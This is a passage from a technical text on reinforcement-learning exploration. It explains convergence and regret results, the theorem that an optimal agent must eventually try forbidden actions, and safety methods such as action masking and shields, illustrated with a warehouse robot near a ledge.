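A learner can seek out neglected actions instead of waiting for random moves to reach them. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, do this with the E3 algorithm. In an unfamiliar state, the learner takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action enough times, it marks the state as known and uses its records as a model of what happens there. From a known state, it plans with the model. If some plan that stays among known states earns close to the best possible reward, the learner follows it. Otherwise, the best policy must often leave the known states, so some plan has a good chance of reaching an unknown state soon, and the learner follows that plan. Each visit to an unknown state adds to the count for that state, and only a finite number of visits are needed to make every state known, so the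 exploration ends.

The guarantee covers the whole process of exploring and learning. With high probability, the learner finds a policy within d of optimal after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the horizon 1/(1 − γ), the largest reward and 1/d. As far as Kearns and Singh knew, no earlier result for general MDPs had bounded the number of steps.

With discounted rewards, however, the guarantee applies from the state in which the learner ends up. Kearns and Singh explain that a discounted learner can't make up for its "youthful mistakes", so the most they can ask is that it behave well from then on. Without the technician, a robot lying on the floor below the ledge could satisfy the theorem by behaving well from there.

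R-max, an algorithm from Brafman and Tennenholtz, needs no separate decision about when to explore. It plans as though every action it has tried too few times led to the highest possible reward forever, so it either earns a high reward or tries those actions more. On the strip, going left looks like the best move until the robot has gone left the required number of times. An optimistic learner can also fail to explore. In the corridor with the button and the two coins, Parisi and colleagues point out that such a learner values both coins equally, so it avoids the button's penalty and keeps going back to the nearer coin.

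An operator can check the log to see which states have enough tries. Calculating how many tries are enough, and how long the whole process could take, requires the number of states, an upper bound on rewards and a horizon. These are easy to specify for a small warehouse map and much harder for a street.

### Regret

For a deployed learner, the reward it loses while learning can matter more than the accuracy of its table. In *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first regret bound for classical Q-learning, without an uncertainty bonus, in discounted MDPs. Their learner mixes uniform moves with a nearly greedy Boltzmann rule. The bound grows roughly as N^0.9 over N steps, compared with √N for methods based on optimism. Ignoring constants, that is about 250,000 versus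 1,000 after a million steps.

The bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 1,000 when γ = 0.9. If rewards are at most 1, no learner can lose more than N in N steps, and 1,000 × N^0.9 is smaller than N only after about 10³⁰ steps. The bound is therefore useless in practice, even if the remaining constants are near 1. The schedule in the theorem is more informative. Its exploration rate falls roughly as 1/n^0.1, where n now counts steps. This is much more slowly than 0.5/n, and the rate is still about 0.25 after a million steps.

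For pure Boltzmann exploration, the regret bound depends on the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one. With γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and a gap of 1, the best bound the theorem's conditions allow is about N^0.994, which is close to losing a fixed amount on every step. The operator doesn't know the gap before learning and can't calculate the regret afterwards, because that requires knowing the value of the best policy.

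### States that never come up twice

Most of these results assume a table of states and actions in which the learner can try every entry many times. A robot that steers by camera can't do this, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, observes that in such environments most states still have a visit count of zero when training ends. A bonus for rarely visited states is then the same almost everywhere and can't guide the learner.

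Designers therefore use *function approximation*, which estimates values from features that many states share. An update after one image also changes the estimates for similar images, so the learner's estimate for a state it has never seen can be reasonable or badly wrong. Sasikumar applies the same idea to uncertainty by counting how often features have appeared, so that a new state with familiar features is treated as less uncertain than one with unfamiliar features. He reports results near the best at the time on several Atari games that are hard to explore. An operator can log the feature count, but it measures familiarity, and two images can share nearly all their features when only one of them contains a ledge.

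The theory for simple exploration rules is less developed here. Singh, Chandak and colleagues leave function approximation to future work, as the E3 paper did in 2002. Nanda and Chen describe an earlier analysis of Q-learning with linear function approximation, in which estimates are weighted sums of features and the learner's policy changes as it learns. That analysis assumes that every policy visits all states with at least some minimum frequency. This is false on the dock, where a robot that always takes the strip never enters the aisle. The analysis therefore assumes away the problem that exploration has to solve.

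Comparable results for Sarsa have a different problem. They require the policy to change only slightly when the value estimates change slightly, but the nearly greedy policy that Sarsa needs can change abruptly after a small update. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that Sarsa finds the best values.

### Several exploratory moves in a row

Some rewards lie at the end of a sequence of moves that the learner has no reason to prefer. If ε = 0.1, there are ten actions, and the sequence needs a particular non-greedy action in each of five states, its probability is

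> 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻¹⁰

On average, the learner completes the sequence once in ten billion attempts, or once in 317 years at one attempt per second. It has to deviate five times in a row, and after each deviation its greedy choice leads it away again, so the sequence is hard to complete even if each state along the way is easy enough to explore on its own. An operator who looks only at the exploration rate will miss the problem, because the rate stays at 10 per cent throughout.

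The calculation depends on what the learner already prefers. If it has never reached the later states and breaks ties at random, it picks the right move in each with probability 0.1, and completes the whole sequence with probability of about 10⁻⁵. The sequence is much less likely if the learner has already learned to go elsewhere because of an easy reward nearby or a small penalty on each step of the path. In that case, raising ε to 0.2 makes the sequence 32 times as likely, but it still takes about 300 million attempts.

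Methods that plan their exploration avoid this multiplication. E3 and the rule that Parisi and colleagues use both pick a neglected target and keep heading for it, so reaching a target five known steps away takes about five steps. These methods first have to learn where each step leads, and they need informative visit counts, which they can't get when states never repeat.

### When the warehouse changes

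The convergence theorems assume that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same. Suppose that after 100,000 trips the warehouse opens a door that makes the aisle the quicker route. A robot that prefers the strip and uses ε = 0.5/n enters the aisle on its nth trip with probability 0.25/n. It has an even chance of never entering the aisle in the next 1.5 million trips, which take nearly six years at one trip every two minutes. With a fixed ε of 0.1, the robot enters the aisle about once in 20 trips and would pass the new door on the same day.

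Shrinking step sizes slow the learner's response to a change even when it keeps trying the option that changed. Suppose an option has succeeded half the time over 100,000 tries, and its success rate then drops to 30 per cent. If another option succeeds 40 per cent of the time, a learner that keeps plain averages needs another 100,000 tries of the first option before its average falls to the level of the second. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the old evidence would lose nearly all its weight within 50 tries, though the learner's estimates would never stop fluctuating.

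An engineer could reset the visit counts and step sizes whenever the environment changes, but somebody has to notice the change first. The robot's own data can reveal a change on the route it uses. If the robot only takes the strip, a new door in the aisle won't appear in its log, so the engineer has to hear about the door from someone else or keep sending the robot down the aisle regularly.

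## Why trying everything breaks an absolute prohibition

The random moves that would take the robot past a new door in the aisle can also take it off the ledge. Suppose the manager adds a rule that the robot must never go left from the strip. Taken literally, the rule contradicts the infinite-visit condition, because no robot can take an action infinitely often and never take it. How much this matters for a robot that works for only a few years depends on how quickly the risk builds up.

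### The chance of never taking the action

Let p(n) be the probability that the robot takes the forbidden action on its nth visit to a state. Assume that the robot makes a fresh random draw on each visit and that every p(n) is below 1. The chance that it gets through N visits without a violation is then

> (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(N))

As N grows, this product goes to zero exactly when p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + … is infinite. One direction follows from the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), so the product is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the first N probabilities. For the other direction, suppose the infinite sum is finite. From some visit onwards, the remaining probabilities add up to less than one half, so the robot has a better than even chance of getting through all of those visits. The earlier visits only multiply that chance by a positive number, so the product does not go to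 zero.

By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, an infinite sum of the probabilities of trying an action at each step also guarantees infinitely many tries. Any schedule that meets the infinite-visit condition for a forbidden action therefore breaks the ban with probability 1.

### Three schedules

Suppose a state has ten actions and the forbidden one never has the highest estimated value. An ε-greedy robot then takes the forbidden action with probability ε/10 on each visit. The table gives the chance of at least one violation.

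| Exploration rate on visit n | After 1 visit | After 1,000 visits | After 1,000,000 visits | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/n | 5% | 31% | 51% | 100% |
| 0.5/n² | 5% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If ε is 0.5/n on the nth visit, a violation is certain in the limit, but the chance reaches 90 per cent only after about 5 × 10¹⁹ visits, or some 200 trillion years at one visit every two minutes. The risk grows fastest early on, reaching 31 per cent within the first thousand visits. With a fixed ε of 0.1, the chance of a violation passes one half on the 69th visit.

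Under the schedule 0.5/n², which does not meet the infinite-visit condition, the robot still has about an 8 per cent chance of ever breaking the ban. Most of that risk comes from the first visit. The robot has the same chance of ever trying any given permitted action that never becomes greedy, so it is fairly safe only because it learns almost nothing.

Changing the constant or the shape of the schedule doesn't help, because ε-greedy exploration gives every non-greedy action the same probability. If a schedule tries each of these actions k times per run on average, the chance that the robot never takes the forbidden one is at most e^(−k). The chance of a violation is therefore at least 63 per cent with an average of one try, and at least 95 per cent with three. With an average of 738 tries, the number derived earlier from Hoeffding's inequality for an error of 0.05, the chance of no violation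 is below 10^(−320). So the conflict also arises in finite runs, as soon as the robot explores enough to learn something.

These figures are on the low side. If all ten estimates start at zero and the robot breaks ties at random, the risk on the first visit is 10 per cent instead of 5.

An agent can keep exploring without breaking the prohibition if it gives the forbidden action probability zero. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) reject plain ε-greedy exploration because a uniform draw over all actions can't exclude the forbidden ones. They want a self-driving car to keep some randomness in its routes forever, so that an attacker who feeds it false traffic reports can't predict where it will go, but the random choices must not include driving off a cliff.

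### Many states

A warehouse has more than one ledge, so suppose the robot uses the 0.5/n² schedule and keeps returning to ten states, each with one forbidden action. Its chance of never breaking a ban is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43 per cent. With a hundred such states, the chance is about 0.02 per cent. Even if the robot visits each of the hundred states only once, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of breaking at least one ban.

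An engineer could shrink the constant until the total risk over all hundred states was 1 per cent. The robot would then have about a one in 10,000 chance of ever trying a given permitted action in a given state, unless that action became the greedy choice.

Basing ε on visit counts makes the problem worse for a robot that steers by camera and never sees the same image twice. Every state is on its first visit, so ε stays at 0.5 under either decaying schedule. If one in ten actions is forbidden at each image, the robot is more likely than not to have taken a forbidden action by the fourteenth image.

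### What one try can cost and what never trying can cost

These calculations count violations but don't measure their severity. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that sees an input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar inputs give similar rewards, and the policy works well on the most familiar input.

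A learner that always commits in the first round can provably have infinite expected regret, however well it behaves afterwards. In one example, the reward for committing falls in proportion to how far the input is from a familiar one, and very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Waiting for a fixed number of rounds before exploring doesn't avoid the problem, nor does committing with some fixed probability. The result depends on this extreme distribution of inputs. If the possible damage has a limit, the expected loss from one try is finite, though it may still be far too large to accept.

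Abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have earned. The forbidden action's entry in the robot's table likewise keeps its initial value, so the robot can never discover that the ban was a mistake. Liaw and Plaut measure the loss this can cause with a problem that lasts T rounds and in which every input is very unfamiliar. Committing always earns 1 in one version of the problem and loses an amount that grows with T in the other. If the two versions are equally likely, a learner that never commits loses T/2 on average, and one that ever commits has an expected loss that also grows in proportion to T, so no amount of caution solves the problem without further knowledge.

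### Keeping away from dangerous states

Sarsa seems to offer a milder solution, since it learns to avoid places where its random moves are penalized. In the three-state example from Singh and colleagues, going right from state y leads to state z, where one of the actions brings a penalty. A learner that never explores never picks that action, so going right is better. When half of all actions are exploratory, the learner sometimes picks it, and going left becomes slightly better.

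In a variant used by Åslund and colleagues, the route through z gives a reward of 16 and the other route gives 15, but a wrong move carries a penalty of 30 in z and only 1 on the other route. If a wrong move leaves the learner where it was, the two routes are equally good when one move in thirty is wrong. Over thirty moves at that rate, a learner in z gains an extra 1 twenty-nine times and loses an extra 29 once. A learner that explores more than this should avoid z.

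This caution helps only a little in the three-state example. Exploration lowers the value of going right from 75.8 to 58.6, and switching to the left recovers only 0.2 of the 17.2 lost. Singh and colleagues note that the difference can be larger in other environments, as it was on the dock. But the learner still enters z at random, just as the cautious Sarsa robot still entered the strip.

If exploration then fades, going right becomes the better choice again and Sarsa returns to the route through z. This is sensible for a learner that maximises reward, because the risk on each visit has fallen. On-policy caution makes violations rarer, but under a GLIE schedule the learner still takes the penalised action infinitely often.

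### Agents that must succeed in every environment

The discussion so far covers particular ways of exploring in a small table of states. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even a very general kind of agent can't find the best behaviour without trying everything.

Their agent may face any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Such an environment can contain traps, change its rules over time and never repeat a state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's value at any moment is the discounted average reward it can expect from then on, so a value of 1 means the maximum reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter had defined two standards of success for such agents in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment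 in the class, the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in the class, the gap's average over time goes to zero.

An ordinary GLIE schedule is not enough to meet either standard. Suppose some feature of the environment can be observed only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With ε = 1/t, the exploration probabilities at those steps add up to only 1, so the agent may never discover it. The agents that succeed use more elaborate methods, such as exploring for long stretches whenever they expect to gain enough information.

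Cohen and colleagues add one condition on the real environment, the *No Heaven* assumption, under which the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as its reward isn't close to the maximum nearly all the time. Without this condition, an agent that was already getting nearly the maximum reward might have no reason to explore.

The proof begins with a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal robot keeps returning to the strip but only ever goes over the ledge nine times, with a technician putting it back each time. A second, hypothetical world is identical to the real one until the tenth fall, after which the robot receives the maximum reward forever. If a program can calculate the real world's probabilities, a program can also calculate the second world's, so the second world is in the class.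 Because the tenth fall never happens, the robot's experience is the same in both worlds.

In the second world, however, the robot is one move away from a value of 1 every time it reaches the strip. Its actual value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption, so the gap between the two values never closes. This means the robot fails in the second world, which contradicts the requirement that it succeed in every world in the class. The same argument works for any other finite number of falls, including none, so the robot must go over the ledge infinitely often if it can. Applying the argument one step at a time extends it from single moves to plans of any fixed length.

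Lai and Robbins used a similar rival problem for bandits. Cohen and colleagues give a more personal version. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think it likely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The second step concerns events, such as the destruction of the agent. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with probability at least δ, for some δ > 0. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. After k separate attempts, the chance that the event hasn't happened is at most (1 − δ)^k, which goes to zero. If δ is one in a thousand, this bound falls below one half after 693 attempts. This proves the theorem that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.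 A slightly weaker version holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

Applied to destruction, this means that the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It doesn't suit the dock example either, since a railing along the strip would make the fall impossible and leave the robot no worse off. The theorem rules out an agent that could take the forbidden action at any time and never does, though it allows for the action becoming impossible.

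### Why a trapped agent still counts as optimal

Both standards compare the agent with the best policy *from its present position*, so a robot stuck on the floor below the ledge counts as optimal, just as the learner in Hell counted as a success. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that an agent that knew the best policy from the start might have gone somewhere else, and that the trapped agent's loss compared with that agent can be huge.

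This makes the theorem stronger. Researchers already knew that agents that achieve low regret in communicating environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Low regret means doing nearly as well as was possible from the beginning. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement, since it allows any loss along the way as long as the agent eventually does as well as it can from its current situation. Cohen and colleagues show that even this weaker requirement leads to disaster.

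In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) states the dilemma in a sentence he credits to Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." An agent that has to succeed everywhere must investigate every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. Leike also identifies when the problem goes away. If past mistakes do less and less harm over time, which rules out traps, and the discounting meets certain conditions, an agent whose expected gap goes to zero also has an average regret per step that goes to zero.

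### Agents that can rule things out, and agents that stop

The theorem's main limit is its assumption that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. The proof depends on including a world in which the tenth fall leads to endless reward. If an engineer tells the robot that there is only concrete below the ledge, that world is no longer in the class and the argument fails for that action. But the engineer has to rule out such rewards for each danger, and can't do so for dangers nobody has thought of. Cohen and colleagues consider such a broad class because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which isn't a finite table of fully observable states.

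A more technical objection is that no real program meets the standard. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, even if only *deterministic* ones are included. The theorem therefore describes an ideal agent and doesn't imply that every learning robot will eventually destroy itself. But the "Try Everything" argument also works for smaller classes of environments, as long as they contain the rival worlds it uses. A designer who wants guaranteed success over a wide class should check whether that class contains them.

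An agent can also stop exploring without ruling anything out. A *Bayesian* agent assigns each possible environment a prior probability, updates it as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. The best-known example in this field is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

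Cohen and colleagues give a small example with γ = 0.9. A safe action always earns 0.5. A second action earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it never starts to pay. At the first step, the agent believes with probability 1/4 that the second action already pays. If it tries the action once and returns to the safe one after a failure, its expected value is

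> 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

which is more than 0.5. (The 0.45 is the value of losing one step and then earning 0.5 for ever.) So it pays to explore early on. Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will never pay is then 102/103, and another try is worth at most

> (102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again. If the second action starts to pay at step 150, the agent misses half of the available reward for ever. Leike describes a general result by Orseau, who calls this the "good enough effect". Any Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable environments will, in some of them, settle for a policy that falls permanently short of the best one.

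For an agent among real hazards, that can be a reasonable trade-off, as Cohen and colleagues say, but it isn't a prohibition. The agent in the example has to explore at first, and would do so just as readily if the second action were forbidden. It stops only when its beliefs imply that the action is a bad bet, and those beliefs depend on the prior somebody gave it.

Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior under which the agent is nearly certain that any departure from a given policy leads to zero reward forever. If that policy never goes left from the strip, the agent obeys the ban from its first trip, without exploring. But it also refuses any permitted action that the policy doesn't take. Its obedience is guaranteed only while the policy's expected reward stays above a threshold, which Leike can set as low as he likes, but not at zero. Below the threshold, the agent has so little to lose that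 it may gamble on an action it believes to be disastrous.

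## Removing forbidden actions before learning starts

An engineer who already knows which actions are forbidden can delete them before the first trip instead of discouraging them through the robot's beliefs or rewards. On the strip, the robot's only move is then "ahead". The actions left in a state are its *permitted set*. The infinite-visit condition now requires the robot to try only those actions infinitely often, so it no longer contradicts the ban.

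In the state with ten actions and the schedule ε = 0.5/n, deleting the one forbidden action leaves the robot nine to choose from when it moves at random. It picks each of them with probability at least 0.5/(9n) on the nth visit, and these probabilities still add up to infinity over all visits. The forbidden action has probability zero on every visit, whereas before the deletion the robot had a 51 per cent chance of taking it at least once in a million visits.

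The convergence proofs still work because they don't depend on how many actions a state has. They rely on a property of the Bellman equation that Chen and colleagues call contraction. If two tables of values differ by at most d in any entry, applying the right-hand side of the equation to each gives tables that differ by at most γd. Only one table can therefore satisfy the equation, and repeated updates approach it. The same holds when the maximum covers only the permitted actions, because the highest permitted values in the two tables also differ by at most d. Q-learning over the permitted set therefore converges to the values of the best permitted policy. With a GLIE schedule over the same set, the robot also ends up following that policy. *β-DQN* (2025) proves a similar result for a learner that maximises only over actions its data cover well enough.

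Deleting the action also changes what Sarsa learns on the dock. With ε = 0.1, the strip was worth only 6.3 because the robot might fall, so Sarsa learned to take the aisle, worth about 8.0. When the robot can't go left from the strip, it gets 9 on that route however much it explores, so Sarsa learns to take the strip instead.

### What must still hold

The smaller environment has to be communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, and deleting actions can break this. Suppose the dock has a parking bay, and the only way out is to reverse across a walkway. If the manager forbids reversing there but still lets the robot enter the bay, then once it enters, perhaps on a random move, it can't leave and never delivers another parcel. Forbidding the move into the bay as well fixes the problem, because every remaining state can still be reached from every other.

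The list also has to be right. If the engineer leaves out a dangerous action, the robot explores it like any other, with the risks calculated earlier. The program must also know which state it is in, since a robot that mistakes the strip for the shelf will apply the shelf's list and may go left. (Methods that have to learn which actions are dangerous face a harder problem, because nobody can give them the list.)

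Correct rules can conflict. If one forbids moving ahead while a person stands in the bay and another forbids waiting on the strip, the robot may have no permitted action. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to combine lists. The program can allow only what both lists allow, or it can apply the first list in states where that list forbids something and the second list in all other states. The second method ignores the second list in some states, so the engineer has to put the safety rules first.

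### What the ban costs

The best permitted policy can't be better than the best policy overall, and it may be worse. Deleting the move off the ledge doesn't make it worse, because the best policy overall never uses that move. If the manager bans the whole strip, the robot has to use the aisle and gets 8.1 instead of 9.

The robot can't learn this figure because it never observes where the strip leads. It can learn only that its own policy is worth 8.1. An engineer can measure how much the ban lowers the return by training in a simulator once with the ban and once without it, provided the simulator models the banned route accurately. Logs from a person or an older system that used the route may also help.

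The drawback of forbidding actions in advance matters more when the list contains guesses as well as real dangers. Stappert and colleagues use such lists to impose rules of thumb, such as never producing more than twice the previous period's demand. In their paint-shop problem, where a program reorders cars to reduce colour changes, such rules led to considerably better policies. In another problem, the learner had to manage peak electricity load with a limited number of switch-offs, and it never did so effectively without these rules. But they also warn that rules that are too strict can keep the learner from finding better actions.

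### Restricting the update as well as the choice

Engineers often keep every action in the program and add an *action mask*, a filter that sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the learner chooses. They can easily forget to apply the mask when the learner updates as well as when it chooses.

Suppose the robot makes a move that earns nothing and arrives in a state with two actions. The permitted one has a correct value of 5. The forbidden one still has its initial value of 10, which the engineer chose because high initial values encourage a learner to try things. With γ = 0.9, the two possible targets for Q-learning are

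> maximum over all actions: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
>
> maximum over permitted actions: 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

If the program uses the first, the robot comes to value the move at 9. It will then choose this move over an alternative worth 7 and collect only 4.5. Normally, the robot corrects an overestimate by trying the action and getting less than expected. Here the mask blocks the action valued at 10, so that value stays in the table and every later visit repeats the mistake. The error also spreads to earlier states, shrinking by a tenth at each step.

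Q-learning can reliably keep forbidden actions from distorting its estimates if its update takes the maximum only over the actions permitted in the next state. Otherwise, the maximum may come from a forbidden action, whose estimate keeps its starting value because the action is never tried. Starting every estimate at zero doesn't always prevent this. In Sutton and Barto's cliff grid, each step gives a reward of −1, so the true values along the way are negative and zero is too high. Sarsa doesn't have this problem because its update uses the action the agent takes next, which is always permitted.

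The mistake can matter even when the forbidden action's value is accurate, for instance because the learner has data from a simulator. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the learner chooses between two branches. The first leads through an unsafe state to a reward of 3, with a safe side exit worth 1. The second is safe and leads to a reward of 2. A learner that applies the mask only when it acts chooses the first branch for the reward of 3, but the mask blocks the unsafe state, so it gets only 1. If the update also applies the mask, the learner values the first branch at 1 and chooses the second.

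Kalweit and colleagues then compared the two methods on lane changes in a driving simulator. The program had to stay close to a desired speed, avoid unsafe lane changes, keep right when there was room, and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds. All the methods learned from the same 500,000 recorded transitions. When the mask was applied only to choosing actions, the car did not change lanes in any of the ten training runs. When the mask was also applied in the update, the car drove fast and broke none of the rules. They prove convergence for a related method, policy iteration, and leave further theory for Q-learning to later work. The lane-change limit depends on a prediction of what the car will do next, so this part of the permitted set is estimated rather than known in advance.

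### Masks in policy-gradient methods

Many current systems don't choose actions from a table of values. In a *policy-gradient* method, a neural network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

> probability of action a = exp(logit of a) / Σ exp(logit of b)

Training raises the logits of actions that led to high rewards and lowers the others. The mask replaces a forbidden action's logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes the action's probability effectively zero.

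Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four actions whose logits are equal, so each has probability 0.25. If the learner picks the first action and receives a reward of 1, the update moves the logits in the direction (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). Masking the third action raises the probability of the other three to 0.33 each and changes the direction to (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the forbidden action's logit gets no direct update. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy, which means the mask doesn't bias the learning.

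Masking also means that the network doesn't learn to avoid the forbidden action. As *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out, training lowers the logit of a permitted action that turns out badly, but not the logit of a forbidden one. Without the mask, the network could therefore give a forbidden action a higher probability than a permitted action that turned out badly.

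Huang and Ontañón tested masks in a small strategy game in which workers harvest resources. Most commands are invalid because they address a square with no unit on it. A random choice of square is valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 300 on the largest. The table shows the average reward per game at the end of training. The penalty column gives the best result among four settings, from no penalty to −1 per invalid command.

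| Map | With mask | Best penalty setting | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. A penalty of −1 taught the agents to avoid invalid commands on most maps, but they earned almost no reward, apparently because the penalty discouraged them from exploring. Agents whose mask was removed after training still harvested some resources, but on the largest map they chose an empty square about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

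Huang and Ontañón also tried applying the mask when the agent chose an action but not when they computed the gradient. This worked on most maps, but on the largest one the agents needed 49 per cent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent when the mask was applied to both, and their policies changed much more abruptly between updates. The experiment is better evidence about learning speed than about safety, because the mask covered only part of each command, so some invalid commands were still possible, and an invalid command in a game does no damage.

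*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, by Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), gives one reason why penalties do so badly. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so when training makes an action less likely where it is useless, the action also becomes less likely in similar states that the learner hasn't reached yet. On the dock, "left" is deadly on the strip but leads from the shelf to the strip. A network penalized for moving left on the strip could become less likely to move left from the shelf in a new warehouse.

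Their theorem shows that the probability can shrink exponentially with the accumulated suppression. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the learner has to descend a staircase to make progress, but the descend action works only on a staircase. Without a mask, the action's probability on a staircase fell from 1/43 (about 0.023) to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

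Removing the mask hurt performance more here than in the strategy game. The average score of Zabounidis and colleagues' largest network fell from 45.6 to −0.9. They then trained the network to predict which actions were valid, while it still used the true mask for learning. It scored 43.2 when the predicted mask replaced the true one. That may be good enough for a game, but they report that such predictions are about 99 per cent accurate, and a robot that misjudged even one ledge in a hundred would break the ban. If the engineer can supply the true mask, the robot should keep using it for as long as it acts.

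### Why a list of single moves may be too short

So far, the robot could always avoid the ledge at the last moment. Suppose instead that it carries a heavy load and slides over the ledge if it enters the strip at full speed, whatever it does next. Deleting "left" on the strip doesn't help, because by then no safe action remains. The program has to forbid entering the strip at full speed, even though that move breaks no rule by itself.

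A *shield* derives such rules from a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. The calculation starts by marking every state in which the system has broken a rule. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield forbids every action that could lead from an unmarked state to a marked one. An unmarked state always has at least one action left, since otherwise the calculation would have marked it. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) correspondingly defines a safe state as one where some strategy keeps the system safe whatever the environment does.

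Their example is a water tank that must neither overflow at 100 litres nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, up to 6 litres can come in before it may close it again, so the tank could reach 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield makes the controller open the valve and fill the tank to at least 4 litres. If the valve then closes at 4, up to 3 litres can drain before it may reopen, leaving at least 1.

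The model can be much simpler than the real environment. For the tank's shield, it must include the limits on the flows and the timing rule, but not the heater's energy use, which the learner is trying to reduce. It must still allow for everything that could happen. If the real inflow can exceed the model's limit and reach 3 litres a second, the guarantee no longer holds. A cautious model also makes the shield forbid some safe actions, such as opening the valve at 94 litres on days when enough water is flowing out.

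A shield also doesn't guarantee a communicating environment. The parking bay is safe, so a shield that prevents only falls would let the robot enter it and stay there forever.

### Before or after the choice

Alshiekh and his co-authors place the shield either before or after the learner chooses an action. A shield placed before the choice gives the learner a list of safe actions, which amounts to deleting the others. The earlier convergence argument then applies, provided that the learner's state includes everything the shield uses. In the tank, whether the valve may close depends on how long it has been open, so the state has to include that time. Otherwise, the same state would allow different actions on different visits, and the environment would no longer be Markov for the learner.

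A shield placed after the choice lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. The robot can then *choose* "left" on the strip infinitely often without ever going left. If the shield always substitutes "ahead", and the learner credits the result to its original choice, choosing "left" there is equivalent to choosing "ahead". Q-learning can converge in this setting too, though the policy it learns may include "left". The learner can instead receive a penalty for each unsafe choice, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the final policy. The shield has to stay on in both cases. The advantage of placing it after the choice is that it also works with a policy that no longer learns.

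Industrial equipment often already has such a filter, a controller that rejects dangerous commands. In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) observe that an ordinary learner can't learn from a rejected command. They add a term to the training objective that teaches the learner to rank rejected actions below accepted ones, and report fewer rejections during learning and faster progress towards good policies.

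For robots with continuous actions, such as motor forces, the program adjusts the action instead of choosing from a list. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, improve a method that reduces motion towards a limit. The original method also weakened motion away from the limit, so a robot near it had trouble moving away, and learning was slow, especially early on. Their version adjusts only the actions that bring the robot closer to the limit. They report significantly faster learning in simulated tasks with the same guarantee, which depends on a perfect model and perfect constraints.

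### When no action is perfectly safe

If the wheels can slip anywhere on the dock, every move may carry a tiny risk of a fall. A strict shield would then mark every state as unsafe and leave the robot with no allowed actions. A *probabilistic shield* instead blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold.

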